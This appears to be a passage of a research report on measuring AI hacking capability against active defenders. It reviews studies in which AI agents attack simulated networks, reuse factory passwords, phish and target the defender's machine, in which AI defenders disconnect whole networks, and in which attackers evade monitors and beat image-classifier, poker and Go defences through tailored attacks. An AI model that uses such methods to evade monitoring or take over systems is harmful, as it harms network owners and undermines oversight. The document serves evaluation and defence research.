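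The shortfall differs a lot between tasks. Nearly doubling the usual maximum budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, added only 0.3 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points. Limits on the number of turns or poor handling of long histories can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve does not prove that e is small.

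METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sensibly suggests that the raw score at a reasonable budget is enough if the score barely depends on spending, but that the measure must account for spending if more of it brings large gains. For the same reason, B(o₀) means little without a stated budget for the attacker.

### Opponents who make things worse for themselves

In the model, the opponent chooses well. Real opponents make mistakes, and a security team could in principle do worse than no team at all. For that team, r would be negative, and an uncontested test could understate the attacker's success even with perfect elicitation.

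The mildest mistake is for defenders to lock themselves out. The small model that did this in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues turned off password logins on its own machine before installing the key meant to replace them, and from hour four it could do nothing. Such a mistake brings r back towards zero because it turns an active defender into a passive one, but it does not by itself push r below zero.

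r can become negative only if the defender does something that helps the attacker. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers against AI defenders on two simulated networks, ten times on each. In one run on the company network, the defender's script for securing its Windows machines left a readable password in a temporary folder, and the attacker found and used it. In the earlier study, a defender changed the administrators' passwords, but the monitoring system recorded the commands. The attacker logged into that system with the factory password and read a new administrator password from the logs.

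Even so, the second defender was probably better than none, since the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11 and needed about three times as long. A defender can make serious mistakes and still leave r positive overall.

Attackers can also use defensive software. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company network, Balassone and colleagues' attackers took over Velociraptor, a program that defenders use to manage and inspect computers remotely, and controlled those computers through it. However, Velociraptor was part of the network whether or not anyone was defending it, and the attacker in the earlier undefended test had used it too. So this is evidence about the risk of a badly secured tool, not about the effect of a live defender.

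A few defended runs went slightly better for the attacker than undefended ones. On a 30-machine network, the attacker captured 21 flags with a defender on one employee's computer and 20 with no defender. On the company network, one attacker took 12 machines, including the one the defender was working from, while the attacker in the best undefended run of the earlier study took 11. These differences are too small to mean much, because each figure comes from a single run and the attackers on the company network had different instructions in the two studies. The evidence shows that defenders can open new ways in, but it doesn't show that they often leave the attacker better off overall.

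An inability claim should still allow for these cases. The passive opponent in the model is the real target with its staff idle, so a test network without the organisation's monitoring servers, remote management tools or employees lacks some of the ways in. On a simulated military network, one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attackers sent 21 phishing emails, but there was nobody to open them. Its failure is weak evidence that it would fail against an organisation whose employees read their email.

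### Example 1: a chance of being stopped at every step

It remains to estimate how large r might be. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 steps. Suppose that defenders have the same independent chance h of stopping the attacker at each step, and that being stopped once ends the attempt. The attack then gets past the defenders with probability (1 − h)³². Multiplying this by the newer Mythos version's 60% success rate gives a rough contested rate.

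| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of getting through all 32 | Contested rate, starting from 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

A defender who misses 98% of steps still cuts the attacker's success nearly in half. Long attacks are therefore vulnerable to even mediocre defenders, even when the attacker scores high on an undefended range. The values of h are invented, though, so the table is not a forecast for Mythos.

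The most worrying assumption is that the steps are independent. Suppose half of all organisations never notice anything, while the other half have a 10% chance of stopping the attacker at each step. The average is still 5%, but an attack on a randomly chosen organisation gets through 52% of the time instead of 19%. The steps of an attack face the same defenders, so their outcomes tend to be correlated, and using an average h makes the defence look stronger than it is.

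Unequal risk between steps matters much less. If h rises steadily from zero at the start of the attack to 10% at the end, the attack still gets through 19% of the time. But the number of steps is doubtful, because the 32 steps are scoring milestones and an agent may make several noisy attempts at each one. With three attempts per step and a 2% risk per attempt, the chance of getting through falls from 52% to 14%. On the other hand, an attacker who loses one machine may still have another, so being stopped once might not end the attack.

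### Example 2: a race against the response team

Defenders can stop an attack by shutting the attacker out at any point before it finishes. Suppose an attack takes 15.4 hours, and the time until the defenders respond follows an exponential distribution with mean T hours. The attack finishes first with probability exp(−15.4/T). The attacker therefore succeeds 94% of the time if the mean response time is ten days, 53% of the time if it is one day, and about once in five million attempts if it is one hour.

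The same attacker can therefore look nearly unstoppable or nearly harmless depending on how quickly defenders respond, which an uncontested test does not measure. Real teams' response times, which a later section covers, matter as much here as the attacker's skill, and so does the attacker's speed. Against defenders with a mean response time of one day, the fastest undefended run on the company network, at 4 hours 11 minutes, would win 84% of the time. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, the median for Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, would win 17% of the time.

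An exponential distribution assumes that defenders who have noticed nothing for ten hours are no more likely to respond in the next hour than they were in the first. The calculation also measures response time from the start of the attack, and assumes that any response ends the attack rather than slowing it.

Response times may well be more uneven than this. Balassone and colleagues' AI defenders first noticed the attacker after anywhere from 8 minutes to over 2 hours, and in three of the 20 runs they never noticed. The attacker's chance of winning depends on this spread as well as on the mean. Suppose defenders catch half of all attacks after an average of one hour and the other half after an average of 47 hours. The overall mean is still one day, but the attacker's chance drops from 53% to 36%. If the defenders always took exactly one day, a 15.4-hour attack would always win.

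This example also shows that e and r are not independent. Giving an agent a larger budget reduces e, but if the agent uses it to run longer, defenders get more time to respond. A security team might prevent some of the extra success that evaluators find at 50 million tokens.

### Example 3: the better system comes second

Two hypothetical systems attempt a 32-step attack. Without a defender, a noisy system succeeds 90% of the time and a quiet one 60%. A defender has a 5% chance of stopping the noisy system at each step and a 0.5% chance of stopping the quiet one. With a defender, the success rate is therefore 0.90 × 0.95³² = 17% for the noisy system and 0.60 × 0.995³² = 51% for the quiet one.

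If elicitation was perfect for both, the uncontested test overstates the noisy system by 73 points and the quiet one by 9. That difference of 64 points is much larger than the noisy system's 30-point lead. The order reverses once the noisy system's risk per step rises above about 1.8%. An uncontested ranking is reliable only if the leading system's margin is larger than the difference between the two overstatements.

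Failing to elicit models' full capabilities can also distort a ranking. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token cap makes the newer models' lead look too small. If the newer models are also noisier, the two errors partly cancel, but evaluators can't count on that.

Besides independence, the example assumes that both systems take the same number of steps and face the same defender, and that h is a fixed property of each system. The last assumption is questionable, because an attacker that knows it is being watched might switch to quieter methods. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it kept scanning ports and guessing passwords noisily. They concluded that their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect attackers.

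This complicates attempts to measure r directly. An evaluator who tunes an agent on an undefended range and then adds a defender learns how much that particular setup loses. A setup tuned against the defender from the start might lose less, because the tuning would have favored quieter behavior. Low scores therefore need the same check for elicitation shortfall in contested tests as in uncontested ones.

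## How much active defenders change the results of AI hacking tests

Researchers can measure the response loss with a matched comparison, in which the same attacker tries to take over the same network with and without an active defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made such comparisons on four simulated networks in April 2026. Depending on the network and the defender, the attacker's success fell to zero, fell by about half or did not change.

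### Where the defenders were

Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source platform. One had 6 machines and 6 flags, and the other had 30 of each. The attacker, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 60 minutes to collect the flags. The researchers tried every arrangement of defenders with two models, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics.

| Defenders | Flags captured, small network | Flags captured, large network |
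| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, on a single machine | 4 | 18, 20 or 21, depending on the machine |
| One on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One in control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

These counts are for Opus 4.6 as the defender. With alias2-mini they were the same, except that the 21 became 20.

A single defender made little difference because the attacker could go around it. The small network had two web servers with the same flaw, so when the defender secured one, the attacker got in through the other. The large network had ten such servers. A defender placed on a database there never encountered the attacker, which hadn't reached the databases in the undefended run either.

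Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measure defensive success as the share of all flags that the attacker failed to capture, which obscures the defender's effect. The database defender scores 33% on this measure, but the attacker missed the same number of flags with no defender, so the defender had no effect on the count.

Single defenders did slow the attacker. On the small network, the attacker took 53 minutes to capture the first flag when Opus 4.6 was defending, instead of 29. On the large network, the delay ranged from 1 to 29 minutes. Each figure comes from one run, so part of the difference may be chance, but a half-hour delay could matter if a human response team was on its way.

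When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing in all eight runs, so chance is a poor explanation. However, the way the defenders achieved this result is a problem.

### Defenders who switch the network off

Before the attacker could establish itself on the large network, the defenders that covered every machine set the firewalls to refuse all traffic by default. This made every server unreachable, which no business could accept. A shop whose website is down all day loses that day's sales whether criminals or its own security staff took it down. The test did not penalize the outage because the researchers scored it by counting flags.

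Even the small drop from 20 flags to 18 happened this way. The defender on one web server blocked all traffic before adding any exceptions, which locked out everyone, including itself. The attacker could then no longer reach that server or one employee's computer.

The model in the previous section has the same gap. A defender who is allowed to disconnect everything can always reduce the attacker's success rate to zero, so the response loss would equal the undefended success rate for any attacker on any network. The response loss is informative only if the defender has to keep the network working.

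For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) held 23 attack-and-defence matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. Each match had two teams of AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to protect a vulnerable machine while attacking the other team's identical one.

| Outcome | Share of 46 team results |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
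| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody got in | 15.2% |

Defenders seem to have a clear advantage until they are also required to keep their services running. More than half of those who patched successfully then no longer count as successful, often because they had changed settings unrelated to the flaw. In one match, neither attacker got in and both defenders patched something, but the teams kept only 0 and 50 of their 200 availability points.

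The researchers conclude that attack and defence are close to parity under these stricter definitions, because neither of the last two rates differs significantly from 28.3%. The data don't fully support this. The 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead over full defence runs from −3.6 to 29.7 percentage points, so a large lead is possible. The rates also measure different tasks, since the defenders started with full control of their machine and the attackers started with only an address. And because every match had a defender, the study can't show how much defenders reduced the attackers' success. It provides much better evidence of how much having to maintain uptime lowers a defender's success rate.

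In later work on automated defence, counting that cost changed which defender ranked first. In the 134 runs of *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the defender that suffered least from attacks also had the highest average defence costs. A different defender, with lower defence costs, had the best overall score.

### Two professional ranges

The other two networks in the April study were commercial ranges that CYBER RANGES provides for military and government exercises. One imitates a technology company, and the other, the military range, imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker again ran on Opus 4.6, and its score was the number of machines it fully controlled.

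| Range | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | None | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 of 15 |
| Military | None | 10 h 05 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22 h 18 min | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
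| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

With the Opus defender on the company range, the attacker needed 12 hours instead of 4 or 5, although it still gained control of the company's central account system. This delay is stronger evidence of an effect than the drop in the number of machines taken. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a 45% drop, from 11 machines to 6, but the 11 comes from the attacker's better session of two without a defender. In the other, the attacker also took 6, partly because some workstations crashed.

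On the military range, the reported comparison is between 16 machines taken without a defender and zero with one. However, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the 16, while the defended runs ended in under 7 hours. It would be fairer to compare the defended runs with the shorter undefended sessions, in which the attacker took 3 to 8 machines. The difference between 3 to 8 machines and zero is still real, and the Opus defender visibly contributed to it. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it everywhere 16 minutes later.

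The zero for alias2-mini is harder to explain. This defender put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack. The researchers credit the range's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. But these should have worked just as well in the undefended sessions, where the attacker took machines every time, so luck or some other difference between the sessions must have played a part. The same could be true of the Opus defender's zero.

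The conditions also favoured the defenders. They started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a full description of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker got little more than a few addresses. Giving the defenders more knowledge of the network is realistic, since a company's security staff should know it better than an intruder does, but giving them half an hour to lock everything down just before an attack is less realistic. The researchers also had to tell the attacker not to target the defender's machine, because it had started to do so.

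In one early run, the attacker had the advantage because the two agents shared a computer, where it found the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Adding an opponent makes a test more realistic but also creates new ways for it to go wrong.

### Twenty more runs on the same ranges

The 20 runs that Balassone and colleagues reported in June 2026 used the same two ranges, again with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. In each run, the researchers told it to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups, such as Russia's APT28, and they tested each imitation against both defending models on both ranges. The defenders again had a 30-minute head start.

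The results were slightly less clear-cut than the binary outcome Balassone and colleagues describe. They count all ten runs on the company range as wins for the attacker, and all ten on the military range as successful defences or stalemates. But in one company run, the attacker took only two firewalls, which doesn't meet the study's own definition of a compromise (control of the central account system, or at least three machines). In one military run, the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers counted that as a defence.

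The binary count also doesn't show how much the defender mattered on the company range. The attackers took 2 to 8 machines against Opus 4.6, averaging 4.6, and 6 to 12 against alias2-mini, averaging 9.8. The undefended attacker in April had taken 6 and 11. The comparison is rough because the agents' software and instructions had changed in between, but it suggests that the stronger defender roughly halved the number of machines taken and the weaker one had no effect.

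Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference between the ranges mainly to network segmentation. The military range is divided into zones with restricted connections between them, which kept attackers at its outer edge. On the company range, an attacker who had gained one foothold could move around fairly freely. But two ranges that also differ in their passwords and other protections aren't enough to isolate the effect of segmentation. Segmentation also can't explain why attackers did better on the military range when it had no defender, because the range was segmented in both cases.

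On the company range, defenders helped themselves most by changing passwords before the attacker arrived, especially the factory passwords on the security tools. When they left those passwords unchanged, the attackers used them. The speed of detection mattered surprisingly little. The defender who lost all 12 machines had detected the attack fastest, after 8 minutes. On the military range, one defender took about 90 minutes to notice anything and still lost nothing.

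Some of these defenders responded early and achieved nothing, so the race in the previous section, where any response ends the attack, can mislead. The relevant measure is the time taken to shut the attacker out, which can be much longer than the time to the first alert.

### The "0–55%" figure

In their abstract, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that defenders reduced attacker success "to 0–55%". The 55% matches the result on the company range, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. Results with single-machine defenders fall outside the abstract's figures. With one of these defenders on the small network, the attacker captured 67% as many flags as it did with no defender. On the large network, it captured 90%, 100% or 105% as many. Against alias2-mini on the company range, it did as well as it had with no defender. Across all the arrangements the researchers tested, the full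 range is therefore 0% to about 100%.

In the June study, Balassone and colleagues misstate this figure. They write that defenders reduced success rates *by* 0–55%, which would mean that attackers always kept at least 45% of their success. But in the original study, attackers had no success at all in several cases.

Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which sells defensive AI and promotes it with the April results in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on the detailed tables more than the headline figures. The tables show the studies' weaknesses quite openly, and most of the objections above come from them.

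### Preparation, detection and response

In all of these tests, the defenders first strengthened the network and then reacted to the attacker, so the results combine the effects of fixed defences and live response. Two other studies help separate the two effects.

*CyberPersistBench* tested the effect of fixed defences alone. Five models attempted the same 128 tasks with built-in security controls switched off and then on, and nobody was watching in either case. Each model had three tries at each task.

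| Model | Controls off | Controls on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% |

The drop in success rate ranges from 13 to 30 percentage points, but every model lost a similar share of its successes, between two thirds and three quarters. The models often mistook a refusal by a security control for an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes. Fixed defences alone can therefore reduce an attacker's successes as much as many active defenders do. In a study that allows a head start, researchers can't attribute the whole loss to the defender's reactions. A third set of runs, in which the defender prepares the network and then leaves, would show how much the reactions add.

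Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, isolate detection instead. Their defender is a language model that reads the target's logs after each of the attacker's moves. If the defender makes a convincing enough case that an attack has happened, a referee, also a language model, cancels the move and forbids the attacker to repeat it. Zheng and Zhu tested four attacking systems, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, against defenders of three strengths. For one of the four, PentestGPT, a person ran the model's commands but made no decisions about the attack. Each figure below is the number of successes in 100 runs.

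| Attacking system | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZERO-APT (Zheng and Zhu's own) | 94 | 77 | 52 |
| Claude Code | 94 | 63 | 37 |
| Aurora | 84 | 20 | 0 |
| PentestGPT | 70 | 41 | 12 |

The weak defender had no detection rules and had to find the attack among ordinary activity. It rarely found it, so the results in the first column are close to results with no defender. The medium defender had four detection rules and logs free of ordinary activity. The strong defender also had information on the attacker's usual methods.

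Aurora and PentestGPT swap ranks between the first two columns, a real case of the reversal in the noisy-and-quiet example. Aurora plans its whole attack in advance, which works well until somebody interferes, while PentestGPT can adjust. An uncontested test would have ranked Aurora higher even though it is more fragile.

The size of the losses is less certain than the order. Clean logs make detection easier than it would be in a busy company, but a caught attacker loses only one move, whereas a real security team might remove it from the network. The referee also told Zheng and Zhu's own system how the defender had caught it, while Claude Code learned only whether it had succeeded. Part of the 15-point gap against the strong defender may come from this feedback, which a real intruder would rarely get.

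The kind of response also matters. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) compared a defender that follows fixed rules with one that adds a language model, using seven prepared attacks on two ranges that include industrial equipment. In one attack, the intruder kept returning with a stolen password, and the rules ended each session until the language model blocked the use of the password. In another, the defender using only rules lost all five flags, which stood for important assets, while the combined defender saved all five. Automatic reactions are thus a poor substitute for a live defender against an attacker who tries again, though the rules worked well against the attacks they were written for.

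### How large the effect is

These tests don't provide a standard discount for turning an undefended success rate into a defended one. For example, the newer Mythos version had a 60% success rate on The Last Ones. If defenders reduced that rate by the same proportion as Zheng and Zhu's medium defender reduced Claude Code's, it would fall to 40%. With the strong defender's proportion it would fall to 24%, and with Aurora's losses to 14% or zero. If defenders had only the effect of a badly placed single defender, it would stay at 60%.

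The spread comes mostly from differences between the defenders, so an estimate for a particular organisation has to start with its security team. The team's coverage of the network matters most, because attackers went around isolated defenders. It also matters whether the team has already removed the easy ways in and whether it is allowed to take systems offline. For the attacker, the ability to change plans after a setback seems to matter most. Without this information, a claim that "defenders would cut this by half" is a guess.

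Estimates of how much active defenders change the results should exclude the cases on the large MHBench network where attackers achieved nothing, because those defenders had shut down the network itself. The results on the company range are more believable because the defenders there were fallible and the attackers often won. They suggest that a competent AI defender considerably slows a capable attacker and limits the damage, but does not reliably stop it on a network with weak passwords and few internal barriers.

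None of these tests used human defenders, so they are weak evidence about ordinary security teams. AI defenders can secure 30 machines in a few minutes, which people can't. But they had an easier job than a real team if the range had little background activity. When Boboila and colleagues gave language models the raw security logs of a live range, even the best model would have had to run 3.7 times faster to keep up, and only 3.8% of its alarms were correct.

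The attackers are also out of date, since all of them ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra. Astra succeeds more often than its predecessor but is not much better at evasion. With such a model, the undefended success rate could rise more than the defended one, making the response loss larger than in any of these studies. Better defending models would also increase the response loss.

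## Defences and game players that did well until opponents adapted

The AI defenders in those hacking tests had to react during an attack, but many opponents have more time. They can get a copy of the system, study it for weeks and prepare a response that works against that system and perhaps no other. Hacking tests have hardly measured this kind of adaptation between attempts. Researchers have measured it for years with image classifiers and game-playing programs, and systems with good published results often did very badly once opponents adapted.

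### Fixed and tailored attacks

An image classifier is a program that labels what is in a picture. An *adversarial example* is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. To find the change, the attacker usually computes the gradient, which is a measure of how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error and repeats this many times, keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, a common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

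One defence is to clean up the picture before classifying it. Another is *adversarial training*, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples. The usual score for a defence is the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still gets right.

A *fixed attack* takes no account of the defence, usually because the attack is older. A *tailored attack*, which researchers call an adaptive attack, is designed against a particular finished defence by someone who knows how that defence works. A defence that has faced only fixed attacks has had an uncontested test.

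The rule in this field is to judge a defence as if the attacker knows how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) says that evaluators should at least assume that the attacker knows the classifier's design and training method and can submit pictures to it. The defender may keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn while the system is running. The paper also rejects artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. The rule is strict because one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack works.

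### What re-testing found

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Seven worked at least partly by making the gradient useless, so the usual attack failed even though images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around this problem, which defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The nine were nearly all the defences of this type at the conference, so the result doesn't come from selecting weak ones.

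One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored about 47%, so adding the encoding made the classifier easier to attack.

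The original results contained a warning sign. Adversarial pictures made for a different classifier cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack aimed directly at the defended classifier cut it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so when the better-informed attack does worse, it is probably faulty. Another check is to let the attacker change the picture without limit. If accuracy doesn't then fall to zero, the attack isn't working properly.

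In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested against attacks tailored to them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been through such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported on every defence they chose.

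One of the largest drops in accuracy was for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This makes the classifier's output jump when the picture changes slightly. With adversarial training, the defence had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

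They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack tailored to an earlier defence. **A poor or poorly elicited opponent therefore makes the system under test look stronger than it is.** The designer of a defence, who usually runs the first test, also has little incentive to keep looking for a better attack.

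### Does the fault persist?

Published defences still fail once opponents adapt, though less universally than before. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that even the simple problem of defending against small changes to pictures remains largely unsolved, and that many evaluations still lack rigour.

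Some recent work still relies on tests against attackers who don't know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that its defence raised accuracy under attack by an average of 52 percentage points when attackers had full access to the classifier but didn't know about the defence. The paper at least states this assumption, so readers can see that the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against attackers who find out about it.

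*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much that assumption can matter. It tests simple defences for AI agents that read web pages as images, against attackers who know about the defence and attackers who don't. When attackers knew about the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. The sample was only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. Athalye and colleagues had defeated JPEG compression, among other defences, eight years earlier.

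Athalye and colleagues' rule does not settle a dispute over another defence, DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to erase the attacker's changes. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report that its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% in the original paper to about 46% in two re-tests, and to 16.8% in a third that removed the effect of randomness. The 16.8% figure is for an attacker who knows the random numbers, which is more than the rule requires, so about 46% is the fairer figure for ordinary use unless somebody finds a better attack. But Liu and Wei count as genuine only the robustness that remains when the randomness is fixed, because they attribute the rest to the difficulty of finding a good attack.

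An attack that beats defences of this kind may already exist. In *TARO* (2026), two standard defences scored 0.0% against an attack designed to beat them, although that attack also makes a different kind of change to the picture. TARO's own defence did much better, but the attack is older than TARO and so was not designed to beat it.

Some defences have survived tailored attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in tests, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect against other kinds of change. Other defences are mathematically proven to withstand any change below a certain size, but that size is usually very small. A defence that scores well against fixed attacks may therefore also withstand tailored ones, but the score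 alone doesn't show whether it will.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise concludes that language-model safeguards that resist fixed attacks may not resist tailored ones.

### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a fixed strategy does against an opponent who has worked out the best reply. Let u(τ, σ) be the average winnings of an opponent playing strategy τ against strategy σ, and let v be what the opponent would win on average if both sides played perfectly. The *exploitability* of σ is

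max over τ of u(τ, σ), minus v.

A best response is the strategy τ that achieves the maximum. If the players alternate seats, v is zero and exploitability equals the amount the best responder wins.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will win a third of games, lose a third and draw a third against opponents who choose at random. A perfect player would get the same results, so a tournament against such opponents would not distinguish the two. But an opponent who notices that a player always chooses rock can play paper and win every time.

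A best response is easy to compute in a small game but impossible in practice to compute in a large one. Any opponent's average winnings against a strategy are still a lower bound on its exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. A strong opponent can therefore prove that a strategy is exploitable by beating it, but a strategy that a weak opponent fails to beat may still be exploitable.

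### Poker programs

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so researchers long compared programs by having them play each other. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs were almost equal. In every match between them, the winner gained less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the second- and third-placed programs against an opponent that knew their strategies. For each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, the opponent looks up how likely the program would have been to bet as it did, then uses these probabilities to estimate which cards the program holds. It picks the most profitable action on the crude assumption that nobody will bet again. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per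 hand.

| Strategy | Average loss to its top rivals in 2016 | Loss to the tailored opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slumbot (second place) | 12 | 4,020 |
| Act1 (third place) | 17 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | – | 750 |

Both programs lost more than four times as much as they would have by giving up every hand immediately. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable. Lisý and Bowling didn't test the competition's winner, though they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

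The results depended heavily on how the researchers set up the opponent. Against a 2013 program called Hyperborean, the opponent won 619 per hand when it could bet from the first round and 5,062 when it had to wait until the third, because it tended to bet too much too early. Against another program, which could tell all hands apart but had planned for only a few bet sizes, the opponent lost 536 per hand when limited to those sizes and won 2,403 when it could choose from 56. An evaluator who had run only the test with limited bet sizes might have concluded that the second program was hard to exploit.

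These programs are about a decade old, so the figures don't measure the best current players. However, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) still uses the method to estimate a lower bound for no-limit hold'em. In toy versions of poker, researchers can calculate a best response exactly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does this to report the share of the possible winnings that its program takes from weak players.

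### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves but had no access to the network's weights.

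The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired KataGo.

So they trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, already a superhuman setting. At ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before, so the estimate gave no useful warning.

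The adversary is not a good Go player. Human amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of playing strength can describe all three results.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested versions of KataGo with more of this training, along with two defences of their own. For the first, they alternately trained the adversary and KataGo against each other over nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network.

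| Repair | Games won by an earlier adversary | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule against passing early | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 0% | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% |
| Different kind of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

Nearly all of these repairs would have seemed successful if they had been tested only against the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack. But every new adversary they trained learned to win, often with another version of the same ring trick. Human players can learn to avoid all these versions fairly easily.

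The columns are not perfectly comparable, because KataGo looked further ahead in some tests than in others. This matters most for the nine-round repair, which made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe. The adversary that won 81% of games against the repaired KataGo won only 4% when KataGo examined eight times as many positions. But the final adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% when KataGo examined over 65,000 positions.

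No repair published since then appears to have withstood newly trained adversaries. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to find situations that a game-playing program handles badly, without training an opponent.

### How much does this matter if few opponents can do it?

A defender of uncontested tests could reply that this standard is too demanding. KataGo does beat the best human players at ordinary Go, and the poker programs were among the best in their competition. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited KataGo's weaknesses in the three years before their work, although many players used it. Finding the ring attack took about 2,200 GPU-days, and Lisý and Bowling's poker opponent had to know how the program would play every possible hand. Most Go and poker players can't do either.

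This is a good reply for some claims, but only the first opponent has to search for the attack. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. The expert won even after giving the program nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Others have since used the attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

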